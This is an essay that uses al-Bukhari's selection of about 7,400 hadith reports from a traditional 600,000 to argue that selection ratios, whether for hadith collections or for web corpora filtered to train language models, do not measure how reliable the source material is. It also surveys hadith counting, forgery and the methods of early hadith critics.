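# Al-Bukhari's 7,400 of 600,000 reports and the reliability of web-scale training data

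## Hadith reports, web corpora and the question the two numbers raise

Muhammad ibn Isma'il al-Bukhari (810–870), a scholar from Bukhara in present-day Uzbekistan, compiled the *Sahih* ("the sound"), a collection of reports about the Prophet Muhammad, called hadiths. Most Sunni Muslims rank the book second only to the Quran. According to the traditional account, repeated in Brown's *Hadith* (2024), al-Bukhari spent sixteen years selecting its contents from 600,000 reports. The finished work contains 7,397 reports with full chains of transmitters, about 1.2% of that total.

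Many writers treat these two numbers as a measurement of how much of the material was true. Investigating Islam (2025), a polemical blog, subtracts one from the other to get "592,603 fabricated sayings". QuranTalk Blog's *mass hadith forgery the foundations of sunni islam* (2025) likewise says the great compilers rejected nearly 99% of reports as fabrications. A report from RAND, the American policy institute, used al-Bukhari's selection to call hadith "at best a dubious, flawed instrument", a passage that Islamic Awareness' *On The Nature Of Hadith Collections Of Imam Al-Bukhari & Muslim* quotes and disputes. An older account by the scholar Duncan MacDonald, reproduced by Bible.ca, is more cautious. MacDonald gave the figures as about seven thousand out of six hundred thousand, added "so at least runs the story", and wrote that the remainder failed al-Bukhari's tests. A report can fail a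 test without being a forgery, so the number of rejected reports is not a count of fabrications.

Developers collect text from billions of web pages to train language models and, like al-Bukhari, discard most of what they collect. If accepting only a small fraction of hadith reports proves that most of them were false, then keeping only a small fraction of web text should prove that most of it is false too.

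### What a hadith report is

A hadith report describes something Muhammad said, something he did, or something that others did in his presence without his objecting. It has two parts. The chain (*isnad*) lists the people who passed the report on, from its source down to the collector, and the text (*matn*) is what they passed on. Brown gives an example from the *Sahih* that theologians later used in debates over whether believers will meet God on the Day of Judgement. In paraphrase, it divides as follows:

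| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Chain | Al-Bukhari had it from Yusuf b. Musa, who had it from Abu Usama, who had it from al-A'mash, who had it from Khaythama, who had it from 'Adi b. Hatim, a Companion (a Muslim who had known the Prophet) |
| Text | The Prophet said that God will speak to each of you directly, without an interpreter and with nothing in between |

Five people thus span the roughly two centuries between Muhammad and al-Bukhari. The chain was meant to make it harder to invent sayings of the Prophet, because anyone who reported one had to name an informant, and critics could then ask about that informant.

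One saying could have several chains of transmission. The *Sahih* opens with the saying that deeds depend on intentions, which reached al-Bukhari through al-Humaydi and Sufyan, according to QuranX's *Sahih Bukhari / Hadith 1*. The saying appears again at number 6689, where Hadith Unlocked's *Forty Ḥadīth of Nawawī* gives the last two links as Qutayba b. Sa'id and 'Abd al-Wahhab. The earlier links in both chains are the same four people. Brown would call this one tradition in two narrations. Al-Bukhari often repeated a tradition under different chapter headings and with different chains, so the 7,397 narrations in his book represent roughly 2,602 traditions. Narrations of one tradition can also differ in wording. In most versions of a famous warning, the Prophet threatens hellfire to anyone who intentionally misrepresents him, but one Companion's version lacks the word "intentionally".

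These details mattered because so much of Islamic law and belief rested on them. Brown points out that the Quran is not a law book and that many tenets of Islamic theology never appear in it, so Muslims looked to the Prophet's example for the rest. The jurist al-Shafi'i (d. 820) argued that a direct report from the Prophet should override the established practice of a local school of law. Jurists based a tax on trade goods on one report. They used another, in which a Companion recalled that Muslims practised coitus interruptus in the Prophet's lifetime, to conclude that birth control was permissible. Scholars still use reports this way. In Cairo in 2003, Brown watched a scholar who would soon be Egypt's chief mufti cite a single report to settle a village quarrel over whether girls could attend a new school alongside boys. The reports' authority also gave people a motive to forge them, and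 rival parties in the early civil wars did so.

Critics responded by grading reports. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026), which proposes borrowing the method for AI systems, lists the four standard grades as sound, good, weak and fabricated. A sound report has an unbroken chain of honest and accurate transmitters and no hidden defect. A good report meets nearly the same standard, but some transmitter is slightly less accurate. A weak report falls short of the critics' requirements, for example because its chain has a gap or a transmitter had a poor memory. A fabricated report is one the critics believed somebody had made up. Textbooks fixed this vocabulary centuries after al-Bukhari, and Brown describes the early critics as working more by intuition, much like a journalist checking a source.

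"Weak" is therefore a judgment about the evidence for a report, and it leaves open whether Muhammad said it. Al-Bukhari's teacher Ahmad ibn Hanbal (d. 855) would use weak reports in law where he had nothing better. Even a verdict of forgery may concern the chain more than the words. ICRAA, a website that defends the hadith literature, cites a notebook of reports that critics called spurious because its transmitter had not heard all of them from the Companion he named. Yet about a quarter of the notebook's texts also appear in the *Sahih* of al-Bukhari or that of his student Muslim, where critics grade them authentic. A tally of rejected chains would count those texts as rejected.

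A report is called "sound" if it met the critics' criteria, but many modern historians doubt that those criteria can trace a report back to Muhammad's lifetime.

### How a web corpus is made

A web corpus is a very large body of text from web pages, assembled to train language models. First, a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and stores a copy of each. Few developers need to do this themselves, because Common Crawl maintains a public archive of web pages. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text, explains that Common Crawl offers its copies free for any purpose. Text extraction software then strips out menus, advertisements and page code, keeping the main body of writing. Deduplication removes repeated documents. Quality filters, which may be simple rules or trained classifiers, then select which remaining documents enter the corpus.

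Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese technology company Meituan, published counts for most of these steps in *CuraWeb*. They began with Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and kept only English text.

| Stage | Documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Raw documents | 184.9 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 41.4 billion |
| After blocking spam and adult sites | 39.1 billion |
| After rule-based filtering | 34.2 billion |
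| After filtering by a trained model | 23.2 billion |

After a second round of deduplication, aimed at near-copies, and a weighted sampling step, the corpus contained 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Smaller languages yield far less text. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a European Portuguese corpus of 41 billion tokens, drawn from 71 collections in the web archive Arquivo.pt.

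In the last step, developers train a model on the text, adjusting it to predict each token from those before it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a mid-sized model, reports 20.7 trillion training tokens, ten times the size of CuraWeb. The order of steps can vary, and in that model's pipeline rule-based cleaning came before deduplication.

### Selection ratio and reliability

If a newspaper editor receives 1,000 letters and prints 10, the selection ratio (the number of items accepted divided by the number available) is 1%. That ratio doesn't show how many of the 1,000 letters were honest.

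The ratio of printed letters to letters received doesn't show how many of the 1,000 were honest. All of them may have been honest, with room on the page for only ten, or 990 may have been lies that the editor caught. Even a reader who trusts the editor completely, and so takes all ten printed letters to be honest, knows only that between 1% and 100% of the 1,000 were honest. To narrow that range, somebody has to read some of the other 990.

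The share of honest letters in the pile is its reliability. More generally, reliability is the share of all items that are sound or true, by a stated test and unit of counting. A reliability figure needs a stated test because a sincere letter can be mistaken, and a stated unit because thirty signed copies of one circular could count as thirty letters or as one.

To get from al-Bukhari's selection ratio to a claim that 99% of reports were false, one has to assume that everything he kept was true and that everything he left out was false. Neither assumption follows from the numbers. Investigating Islam goes on to doubt the accepted reports too, which drops the first assumption while keeping the second. But the second does nearly all the work, because it covers 592,603 of the 600,000 items. (It is also disputed what those 600,000 items were.)

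QuranTalk Blog applies the same subtraction to Ibn Hanbal. He reportedly reviewed 750,000 reports and put about 30,000 in his *Musnad*, and the blog concludes that he thought over 700,000 were fabricated. But according to Brown, Ibn Hanbal acknowledged that the *Musnad* itself contained unreliable reports. He meant it as a reference work for students of law, and he held that anything in it was at least admissible in argument. If he included reports he considered unreliable, the number of reports in the *Musnad* doesn't measure how many he believed to be true.

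The filtering of web corpora is better documented than al-Bukhari's, and it also shows that the share of documents removed doesn't measure how many were false. Li and colleagues removed 161.7 billion of their 184.9 billion documents, or 87%, but 143.5 billion of those were exact copies, which are as true as their originals. The share removed also depends heavily on where the developers set their thresholds. The traditional rules would have kept 12.7 billion of the 39.1 billion documents that reached the rule-based stage, about a third. The looser rules that Li and colleagues preferred kept 34.2 billion of the same documents, close to nine in ten.

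The model-based stage did not test for truth either. It scored each document on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and dropped any that fell short on one of these, so a false document could pass if it scored well on all four.

### Where the two cases differ

Most web pages lack the named chains of narrators that came with al-Bukhari's reports. A page may name its author, but it rarely records who told the author, or who told that person. Corpus builders often discard what little source information a page has. *CORTEX* compares its own pipeline with those behind four well-known corpora, FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, and finds that none of them extracts page metadata such as the date of publication. A web address, if it survives, identifies where a text appeared, which is at best the last link of a chain. For most of the web, nobody has a list of narrators to grade one by one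 for honesty and accuracy, as hadith critics did.

Hadith reports and web pages also make different kinds of claim. A hadith report claims that Muhammad said, did or allowed something, and that is either true or false, even if no one can now establish which. A web page may make forty factual claims, of which thirty-seven are right. It may instead contain a restaurant review, a prayer or a chapter of a novel, and a novel is not false in the way a forged report is. Anyone giving a figure for the web's reliability therefore has to specify whether it counts pages or claims, and how text that makes no factual claims is counted. Proof that a web page came from its stated author also leaves its accuracy open, whereas for a believing jurist, showing that the Prophet gave a ruling largely settled its authority.

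The selection methods also differ. One scholar chose the contents of the *Sahih*, and he could weigh a doubtful case on its particulars. If the traditional figures are right and he considered each report once, he assessed about a hundred a day for sixteen years. No person could read 39 billion documents, so software applies one set of thresholds to all of them, and its mistakes affect whole classes of text at once. Li and colleagues found that a common rule against pages with too few alphabetic characters, meant to catch garbled text, was also removing mathematics because of its formulas. Their own quality scores came from a small model trained to reproduce GPT-4o's judgements on 500,000 documents, so one language model's judgements helped determine the training data for later ones.

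The web is much easier to study in one respect. Al-Bukhari left no list of the 600,000 reports, so nobody can now draw a few hundred at random to see what he passed over. Common Crawl is public, and the pages discarded from it can still be sampled.

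## What the sources say about the 600,000 and the 7,400

### Where the 600,000 comes from

Writers who cite the 600,000 figure usually take it from the *History of Baghdad*, a biographical dictionary by al-Khatib al-Baghdadi (d. 1071), who worked about two centuries after al-Bukhari's death. Al-Khatib gave a chain of transmitters for the figure, as collectors did for reports about the Prophet. In the version that Islamic Awareness translates, a man called al-Sa'dani heard "some of our companions" relate that al-Bukhari had selected his book from about 600,000 reports. Al-Sa'dani doesn't name these companions, who were his own colleagues rather than people who had known the Prophet.

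If al-Sa'dani had passed on a ruling of the Prophet through such a chain, hadith critics would have graded it weak, because they could not have checked the reputation of an unnamed man.

Al-Khatib also recorded the figure by another route, which IslamQA, a Muslim question-and-answer website, quotes in *How did Imam al-Bukhaari collect 600,000 hadiths in 16 years?* In this version, Abd al-Rahman ibn Rasayin says he heard al-Bukhari give both the sixteen years and the 600,000. The man who heard the remark is named here, but IslamQA doesn't list or grade the people who passed it from him to al-Khatib, and there could have been several over two centuries. Still, critics accepted that a second, independent route could strengthen a weak one, so it is reasonable to believe that al-Bukhari, or someone close to him, gave this number.

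Al-Bukhari probably didn't count the 600,000. Al-Sa'dani's version has "about" before the number, and biographers gave similarly round totals for other collectors, such as 500,000 for Abu Dawud, who compiled another of the main Sunni collections. The figure also covers more than the sixteen years. Someone had divided 600,000 by sixteen years, got 4.6 hadiths an hour with no sleep, and tweeted this as proof that the story was absurd. IslamQA replied that al-Bukhari spent the sixteen years choosing reports, and that he had been memorising them since he was about ten.

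### What counted as one hadith

The figure of 600,000 is less startling given that collectors counted every chain of transmission as a separate hadith, even when the text was the same, as the hadith scholar Muhammad Mustafa Azmi (also spelled al-Azami) explains in *The Problem of Enormous Numbers of Hadith*. Abd al-Rahman ibn Mahdi (d. 814), an early critic, said he had thirteen traditions from the Companion al-Mughira about one habit of the Prophet, wiping over his leather socks when he washed for prayer. A century later Ibn Khuzayma gave some thirty chains for a single occasion when the Prophet's wife A'isha cleaned a cloth.

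Collectors used this redundancy to check reports against one another. One transmitter, Yazid, related that the young Ibn Abbas stood on the Prophet's right during a night prayer and that the Prophet moved him to the left. Al-Bukhari's student Muslim cited thirteen chains in which Ibn Abbas stood on the left and was moved to the right. Muslim traced most of these chains only to about 748, and Azmi estimates that he would have had at least fifty if he had continued them to his own day, a century later.

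Islamic Awareness illustrates the growth with a simplified model in which one Companion tells a saying to two students, each of them tells two more, and so on. The number of chains goes from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, so after four generations one text counts as sixteen hadiths. If each person teaches *k* students, one text has *k*ⁿ chains after *n* generations.

Nabia Abbott, a historian of early Arabic papyri, applied the idea to the whole literature in 1967. In the passages that Islamic Awareness quotes, she argues that the growth of hadith in the second and third Islamic centuries was mainly in parallel chains and far less in content. She estimated that one to two thousand Companions and senior Successors (the generation after the Companions), transmitting two to five traditions each, would be enough to produce the totals that biographers gave for the great collectors.

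Her figures imply between 2,000 and 10,000 traditions at the start. Doubling over four generations would turn these into between 32,000 and 160,000 chains, well short of 600,000. Reaching 600,000 in that time would require each person to have a modest number of students, just under three if there were 10,000 traditions at the start and just over four if there were 2,000. Azmi notes that at least fifty students of the scholar al-Zuhri made written collections from him. If each wrote down 500 traditions, that would make 25,000 hadiths, and if each then had two or three students, there would be up to 75,000 by the end of the second Islamic century.

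This arithmetic shows that 600,000 chains could have grown from a few thousand genuine traditions, but not that they did. An invented saying multiplies at the same rate as a true one once people start repeating it. Abbott's further claim that transmitters scrutinised traditions at each step needs separate evidence. The model also describes every chain in circulation, whereas al-Bukhari supposedly held the 600,000 himself, so he would have had to track down a large share of the people at the ends of the chains.

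James Robson, who translated a major hadith collection into English, also said that a text with three different chains would count as three traditions, so this explanation of what was counted does not come only from defenders of hadith.

Some of the 600,000 reports may not have been about the Prophet. Azmi points out that some scholars also used "hadith" for the sayings and legal decisions of Companions and Successors. The historian Christopher Melchert, in *Bukhārī’s Kitāb Tafsīr al-Qurʾān*, notes that scholars restricted the word to reports from the Prophet only well after al-Bukhari's time. An unknown share of the 600,000 would then have been material such as a Successor's legal opinion. Al-Bukhari could have left such an opinion out of a book about the Prophet without doubting that the Successor had held it.

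Usage also varied. Azmi thinks that biographers who give small numbers, such as 1,000 hadiths for al-Zuhri, most probably mean distinct texts. That may reconcile two conflicting accounts in his own evidence. In one, Ibn Hanbal puts the number of sound hadiths above 700,000. (The online text of Azmi has 7,000,000, almost certainly a misprint, since he puts the total in circulation at about 750,000.) In the other, Ibn Hanbal and four other authorities put it at just 4,000, which Azmi calls "incomprehensible". Both figures could be right if Ibn Hanbal was counting chains and later opinions in the first and texts of the Prophet's sayings in the second.

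### Counting the accepted reports

Scholars also disagree about the number of reports in the *Sahih*, even though anyone can count them. Muntasir Zaman surveys the totals in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Islamic Studies*. The figure of 7,397 comes from Ibn Hajar (d. 1449), who wrote the best-known commentary on the book. The most common figure today, 7,563, comes from the numbering of a modern editor, Muhammad Fu'ad Abd al-Baqi. Khaldun al-Ahdab reviewed the competing totals in 2015 and argued for 7,208. Robson and Melchert both give 7,275.

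| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 7,208 | Al-Ahdab | His corrected count, repeats included |
| 7,275 | Robson, Melchert | Repeats included |
| 7,397 | Ibn Hajar | Reports with full chains, repeats included |
| 7,563 | Abd al-Baqi | Numbered items, including some with incomplete chains and some that are not about the Prophet |
| 2,602 | Ibn Hajar | Repeats removed |

Melchert and Azmi both cite Ibn Hajar's introduction, Melchert for 7,275 and Azmi for 7,397. Ibn Hajar probably mentioned an earlier total and then gave his own count.

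The counters worked by hand and had to decide for themselves what to count. In 153 places al-Bukhari gives a report with more than one chain, which a counter may take as one item or several. His chapter headings contain another 1,341 reports with incomplete chains and 1,608 statements from people after the Prophet. Another 344 reports appear only as corroboration. Adding the 1,341 reports with incomplete chains and the 344 corroborating reports to Ibn Hajar's 7,397 makes 9,082.

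The choice of count makes little difference to the famous percentage, which ranges from 1.20% for 7,208 reports out of 600,000 to 1.26% for 7,563. Removing the repeats changes it far more, because they make up 4,795 of the 7,397 reports, or 65%.

Few of these repeats are exact duplicates like copied web pages. Al-Masoud (2026), in *A Summary of Imam al-Bukhari's (d. 256 AH) Methodology in His Sahih*, found only 107 reports that recur with the same chain and the same text. The rest have a different chain, different wording or a different portion of the text, so a counter has to judge when two of them are the same tradition. Robson gives totals without repetition of 4,000 and 2,762, while Ibn Hajar gives 2,602.

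### What al-Bukhari left out, and why

Al-Bukhari reportedly said that he put only sound reports in the book and left out other sound ones to keep it from growing too long. *Compilations of the Authentic Collection and Its Copies* (2013), an Arabic study of the transmitted versions of the *Sahih*, notes that almost everyone who discusses his criteria cites this saying. It concludes that he never undertook to include every sound report, whether his own or other people's.

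This saying has a better chain than al-Sa'dani's. According to Islamic Awareness, al-Khatib got it from al-Malini, who got it from Ibn Adi, who got it from al-Hasan ibn al-Husayn al-Bukhari, so every transmitter is named. The website may have left out one link, since *Compilations of the Authentic Collection* records a different saying that goes back through the same three men to Ibrahim ibn Ma'qil, a student of al-Bukhari who transmitted the *Sahih*.

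The wording is less certain. In Azmi's translation, al-Bukhari left out "many more authentic traditions than this", which would mean that most of the sound reports are outside the book. Islamic Awareness gives one version in which he omitted sound reports for fear of making the book too long, and another in which he omitted those he "could not get hold of". The website also quotes a modern scholar, Muhammad Ajaj al-Khatib, who thought al-Bukhari was referring to extra chains of transmission for hadiths already in the book. If so, the sound reports he left out might add very little to what the *Sahih* relates about the Prophet. The saying contradicts the idea that he considered everything outside the book false, but it doesn't establish how many other sayings of the Prophet he accepted.

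Al-Bukhari's title supports the claim that he was selective. It begins *al-Jami' al-musnad al-sahih al-mukhtasar*, which Melchert renders roughly as "the comprehensive, fully supported, sound epitome". The last word, *mukhtasar*, means abridged. It also appears in the title of a manuscript volume at the Library of Congress, *al-Sifr al-thālith min al-Jāmiʻ al-ṣaḥīḥ al-mukhtaṣar min umūr Rasūl Allāh*. Azmi takes the word as proof that al-Bukhari never attempted a complete collection, and writes that he wanted a manual, as his teacher Ishaq ibn Rahwayh had wished.

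Al-Bukhari arranged that manual by subject, in ninety-seven chapters, so a report needed a relevant chapter as well as a good chain. About 55% of the reports concern law. Manners and history, including the Prophet's campaigns, account for 11% each, and the merits of notable people and commentary on the Quran for 7% each. Devotional reports meant to soften the heart and reports on theology make up 4% each, and those on the end of the world 1%. Al-Bukhari could easily have left out a sound report because he had already covered its subject or had no chapter for it.

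Al-Bukhari was willing to use extra space for this arrangement. He cut single reports into parts and placed them under different headings, as Al-Masoud describes. The chapter on the Quran has 503 reports, but Melchert counts only 68 once repeats are excluded. Melchert suggests that al-Bukhari repeated the others there to show that the Quran and the hadith complement each other. This is hard to reconcile with the saying about length, since an author whose only worry was length would hardly have given 65% of his book to repeats. Al-Bukhari seems to have preferred repeating a report that suited his argument to adding a new one that didn't.

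Other collectors also did not choose reports on soundness alone. Muslim reportedly said that he had left out reports he considered sound and kept only those that met criteria scholars agreed on. Abu Dawud said that some of the 4,800 reports he included were not sound.

### The ratio under each reading

In another saying, quoted by the biographer al-Dhahabi (d. 1348), al-Bukhari put the number of hadiths he had memorised at 100,000 sound and 200,000 less than sound. These figures make several different ratios possible.

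| Calculation | Result | What the two numbers are |
|---|---|---|
| 7,397 of 600,000 | 1.2% | Narrations he published, out of narrations he collected |
| 2,602 of 600,000 | 0.4% | Texts out of chains, so the units differ |
| 100,000 of 300,000 | 33% | Hadiths he graded sound, out of those he memorised |
| 100,000 of 600,000 | 17% | Sound hadiths he memorised, out of everything he collected |
| 7,397 of 100,000 | 7.4% | Narrations he published, out of sound hadiths he memorised |

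The 33% is the closest figure here to an estimate of reliability by al-Bukhari's own test, because it depends on his grades and not on how much he had room to include. Both of the numbers behind it also come from the same saying and are presumably in the same unit. But it covers only the reports he memorised, and he may have tried harder to memorise good ones than bad ones.

The 17% figure combines two sayings about different bodies of material. Even if the 300,000 memorised hadiths were all among the 600,000, the other 300,000 would have no grade, and the calculation treats them all as unsound. If al-Dhahabi's figures are right and count chains, the 7.4% figure means that al-Bukhari left out more than 92,000 hadiths he considered sound, so omission can't be equated with rejection.

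Comparing texts with texts would be more informative, but nobody knows how many texts the 600,000 chains contained. If the average text had three chains, as in Robson's illustration, there were 200,000 texts and the *Sahih* has 1.3% of them. If it had thirty, there were 20,000 texts and the share is 13%. Azmi mentions collectors who claimed to have every hadith by a hundred routes, which would mean 6,000 texts and a share of 43%. The true average was probably nearer the low end of this range, since scholars singled out Azmi's examples for having so many chains. These figures also assume that all 600,000 were reports about the Prophet.

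### The 99% reading and the reply

Alfred Guillaume, a British scholar of Islam whom Azmi quotes, wrote that al-Bukhari had reduced a "vast number of forgeries or dubious reports" to fewer than 3,000 hadiths. He concluded that "less than one in every 200 traditions" then in circulation could pass al-Bukhari's test. Cheryl Benard's 2003 report for RAND gives a similar account. In the passage that Islamic Awareness reproduces, al-Bukhari examined 600,000 hadiths for authenticity, "eliminated all but 7,600 of them", and then deleted some as redundant, leaving about 4,000.

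Guillaume and Benard both removed repeats from the accepted reports but left them in the 600,000. Counting repeats in both figures changes Guillaume's one in 200 to about one in 81. Both also treated every report al-Bukhari left out as having failed his test. Norman Geisler and Abdul Saleeb, Christian writers whom Islamic Awareness quotes, went further. They started from 300,000 hadiths, of which al-Bukhari thought 100,000 "might be true", yet claimed he admitted errors in more than 295,000.

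Azmi replies that al-Bukhari never claimed the reports he left out were spurious. He adds that a low grade could rest on the chain of transmission alone, so a scholar who called 200,000 hadiths less than sound was questioning 200,000 chains. Some of the texts may have been false, and others may also have reached the scholar through a better chain.

Guillaume's phrase "forgeries or dubious reports" is easier to defend than his fraction. By al-Dhahabi's figures, al-Bukhari would not vouch for two-thirds of the hadiths he had memorised, and Azmi's point about chains doesn't make those hadiths sound. Islamic Awareness overreaches in the other direction when it treats al-Bukhari's freedom to omit sound reports as evidence that Islamic traditions in general are authentic, because a collector can have more sound reports than he needs and still find many bad ones. None of these sayings includes a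 number for how many of the 600,000 al-Bukhari thought were fabricated.

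## How reports were forged and how critics tested them

### Why people forged reports

Nobody disputes that people forged hadith reports, since early Muslim critics complained about it constantly. Brown (2021) writes in *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism* that lies about the Prophet multiplied after 711, when Anas ibn Malik, the last of the major Companions, died in Basra. Until then, anyone who invented a saying risked being contradicted by a senior Companion. Brown puts the heyday of forgery in the first four hundred years of Islam, which include al-Bukhari's whole life.

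Political disputes produced many forgeries. When Ali, the fourth caliph, went to war with Mu'awiya, the governor of Syria, Ali's supporters circulated a saying in which the Prophet told Muslims to kill Mu'awiya if they saw him in the Prophet's pulpit. Mu'awiya's supporters replied with a saying that likened Mu'awiya to a prophet. Followers of the schools of law also forged reports against their rivals. In one, the Prophet foretells two later jurists by name, praising Abu Hanifa as the lamp of the community and warning that al-Shafi'i would do more harm than Satan. Accounts of forgery can be partisan too. The historian al-Mada'ini (d. 843) reported that Mu'awiya had encouraged forgery on a large scale, but Brown points out that Mu'awiya's enemies may have made this up.

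Street storytellers in cities such as Baghdad entertained crowds with Jewish, Christian and Persian lore that they attributed to the Prophet. In one tale, he meets a great-grandson of Satan who has been alive since the days of Cain and Abel. Other forgers wanted to make people more devout. Abu Isma circulated reports about the merits of reading particular chapters of the Quran. When people asked why nobody else had heard them from his source, he admitted inventing them to draw Muslims back to the Quran. Ghulam Khalil, a holy man so beloved that Baghdad's markets closed on the day he died, said he had forged reports to soften people's hearts. Some of these forgers argued that the Prophet had forbidden lying about him, not lying for him. The critic Yahya al-Qattan (d. 813) said he had seen no one lie about the Prophet more than people known for their piety.

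Many false attributions were honest mistakes. Transmitters sometimes credited the Prophet with a remark by a Companion, or with a proverb. Ibn Uyayna, a respected transmitter, passed on a prayer in which the Prophet sought refuge from four things. He then explained that the original had listed three, and that he had added one himself but no longer knew which.

Forgers also invented chains, and Brown thinks this was arguably more common than inventing texts. Amr ibn Ubayd (d. 761), a theologian, wanted to cite in debate a saying that his opponents already accepted as authentic: "He who carries weapons against us is not one of us." He had no chain of his own for it, so he claimed to have heard it from his teacher. The critic al-Daraqutni (d. 995) described a notebook of sayings in praise of reason that one man forged and three others took up in turn, each supplying new chains. A collector who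 found the same forged sayings through all four men could think that the four versions confirmed one another, and he would count each saying four times.

### How many forgeries there were

The figures for forgery are no more reliable than the 600,000. The best known comes from a supposed confession by Ibn Abi al-Awja', whom the authorities in Iraq executed for heresy around 772. As he went to his death, he is said to have boasted of inventing 4,000 reports that forbade what God allowed and allowed what God forbade. Al-Tabari (d. 923) included the story in a history he finished some 140 years after the execution. Hammad ibn Zayd (d. 795), a contemporary of Ibn Abi al-Awja', reportedly gave the same figure for the forgeries of all the heretics together. Both figures can be right only if Ibn Abi al-Awja' did all the heretics' forging, and it seems more likely that people simply associated the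 number 4,000 with heretics.

A condemned man also had a motive to exaggerate, because the claim would make Muslims doubt reports he had never touched. No list of the 4,000 survives. Even if the number is right and each forged text spread through three chains, they would account for only 12,000 of the 600,000 reports, or 2%.

Critics began to write books of forgeries around the year 1000, and historians can count the entries in them. The oldest surviving one, by al-Maqdisi (d. 1113), has 1,119 entries. But al-Maqdisi worked more than two centuries after al-Bukhari, largely from earlier critics' notes, and he can't have listed forgeries that had dropped out of circulation by then.

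Ibn al-Jawzi (d. 1201), a Baghdad scholar, compiled the most famous of these books, the *Kitab al-mawdu'at*, which fills three volumes in a modern edition. Later critics thought he had condemned too much. Ibn al-Salah (d. 1245), who wrote the standard textbook on hadith criticism, complained that a recent collection, evidently this one, included many reports that were weak rather than forged. Brown (2008) mentions in *How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism* that Ibn al-Jawzi even listed some reports from al-Bukhari's *Sahih*. Al-Suyuti (d. 1505) discussed those reports in a book about Ibn al-Jawzi's collection.

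Forgeries are hard to count, partly because early books of forgeries listed a text for having one faulty chain, even if it also had a sound one. Critics also disagreed about how much support several weak chains together gave a text. In one saying, the Prophet calls himself the city of knowledge and Ali its gate. Seven early critics, including al-Bukhari, dismissed various versions of it as baseless. Three later critics, including al-Suyuti and Ibn Hajar, decided that the same versions taken together made it good enough to use. Anyone counting forgeries would have to choose which critics to follow.

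### The critics' checks

A critic first checked the chain of transmitters for gaps. If a scholar born after the Prophet's death quoted him without naming a source, at least one transmitter was missing, and critics usually treated the report as unreliable. They made exceptions when they could work out who the missing person was. Al-Shafi'i accepted such reports from Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab because the source Sa'id left out was his father-in-law, the Companion Abu Hurayra.

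The critic then asked whether each pair of neighbours in the chain could have met. He compared the teacher's date of death with the student's age and checked whether they had been in the same place at the same time. He also checked the wording of the chain. A transmitter who said "he narrated to me" claimed to have heard the report in person, whereas "according to" could conceal a go-between. Often the go-between was harmless, such as a classmate who filled in what the student had missed while out of the room. But some transmitters used vague wording to hide a source whom critics distrusted. Shu'ba (d. 776), one of the first great critics, went through the reports of his own teacher Qatada and found that Qatada had heard only three reports directly from Abu al-Aliya, a man he cited.

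Critics next examined each narrator's character and accuracy. Lying about the Prophet disqualified a man however good his memory was. Al-Shadhakuni (d. 848 or 849) knew more hadith than almost anyone of his time, but critics excluded him because he altered reports to suit the occasion. They were far more lenient about other failings. Ibn Ulayya once got so drunk that he had to go home on a donkey, but critics kept accepting his reports because they were accurate. Theology mattered less than later textbooks suggest. Al-Bukhari took two of the reports in the *Sahih* from Imran ibn Hittan, who belonged to the Kharijites, a sect that Sunnis regarded as heretical.

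If critics couldn't identify a narrator, they rejected his report. By the mid-ninth century they generally required two well-known transmitters to have reported from a man before they would rate him. Ibn Abi Hatim (d. 938) recorded a scale of eight grades. Jurists could rely without hesitation only on narrators in the top grade, but even a "weak" narrator, in the seventh, could help to corroborate someone else. Critics discarded a man's reports entirely only if he was in the eighth grade, which was for liars and others they had abandoned.

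Critics checked every transmitter in a chain except the first, the Companion. By about 900, Sunni scholars held that no Companion would have lied about the Prophet, and they counted as a Companion any believer who had seen him even for a moment and died a Muslim. They had religious grounds for this view, but Brown adds that in practice the earliest critics had no means of grading most Companions, because they had met only the youngest.

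A forger could still attach an invented text to a chain of excellent narrators, so critics looked for corroboration of the report itself. Ibn Hibban (d. 965) explained the procedure with a report that Hammad ibn Salama had from Ayyub, who had it from Ibn Sirin, who had it from Abu Hurayra. If none of Ayyub's other students knows the report, the critic first checks that several of Hammad's own students have it, to be sure that Hammad said it. He then checks whether any reliable person besides Ayyub reported it from Ibn Sirin, whether anyone besides Ibn Sirin reported it from Abu Hurayra, and whether any Companion besides Abu Hurayra reported it from the Prophet. If he finds corroboration at any of these stages, the report has some basis. If he finds none and the report also contradicts what these men are known to have transmitted, Ibn Hibban concludes that the lone narrator forged it.

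Even a chain that passed these tests could have a hidden defect, which critics looked for by comparing versions, as Muslim did with reports of Ibn Abbas's night prayer. If most good transmitters attributed a saying to a Companion and one attributed it to the Prophet, critics took the lone transmitter to be mistaken, however strong his chain looked. This work required huge numbers of parallel versions. By the fifteenth century, al-Suyuti admitted, critics no longer had the notebooks and records of dictation sessions that their predecessors had used, and they depended largely on earlier verdicts.

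Al-Bukhari never set out his conditions, and the *Sahih* has no introduction, so later scholars inferred them from his choices. They generally think he required, besides the usual conditions for a sound report, evidence that each pair of consecutive narrators in a chain had met at least once. Muslim argued that it was enough for the two to have lived at the same time and probably met. Al-Bukhari's surviving verdicts fit the stricter rule. He rejected a report that bars children born outside marriage from heaven because at two points in its chain the narrators had never met. He accepted a report without corroboration if the narrators in its single chain were masters such as Malik and al-Zuhri. Critics accepted a report about the Prophet entering Mecca in a mail helmet for the same reason.

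### Grading narrators by comparison

Critics knew most narrators only through their reports. To grade a long-dead narrator, they gathered everything he had passed on from each of his teachers and compared it with what those teachers' other students had passed on.

Suppose a student passes on 50 reports from one teacher. The teacher's other students pass on 46 of them in much the same form, and he alone has the other four. His rate of agreement is 92%. The critics set no minimum rate, but they would probably have called him reliable, since they expected some mistakes from everyone. Ibn Mahdi said that if they abandoned every narrator who made errors, all the hadiths would disappear.

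The critic would then look at the four. If the student had spent ten years with the teacher and the others only six months, he could easily have heard things they hadn't. When somebody asked the critic Abu Hatim al-Razi to fault a secretary who had unique reports from his employer, the scholar Layth, Abu Hatim replied sarcastically that the man had lived and travelled with Layth. But critics rejected an obscure student's reports from a famous teacher if none of the teacher's many respected students recognised them.

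Whether the four unique reports need explaining depends heavily on the number of fellow students. Suppose each of them missed one lesson in five, independently of the others. A single fellow student would have missed about ten of the 50 reports, so four unique ones would not be unusual. With two fellow students, the expected number of reports that both missed falls to two. With five, the expected number that all of them missed is about 0.02, and the four reports would need some explanation.

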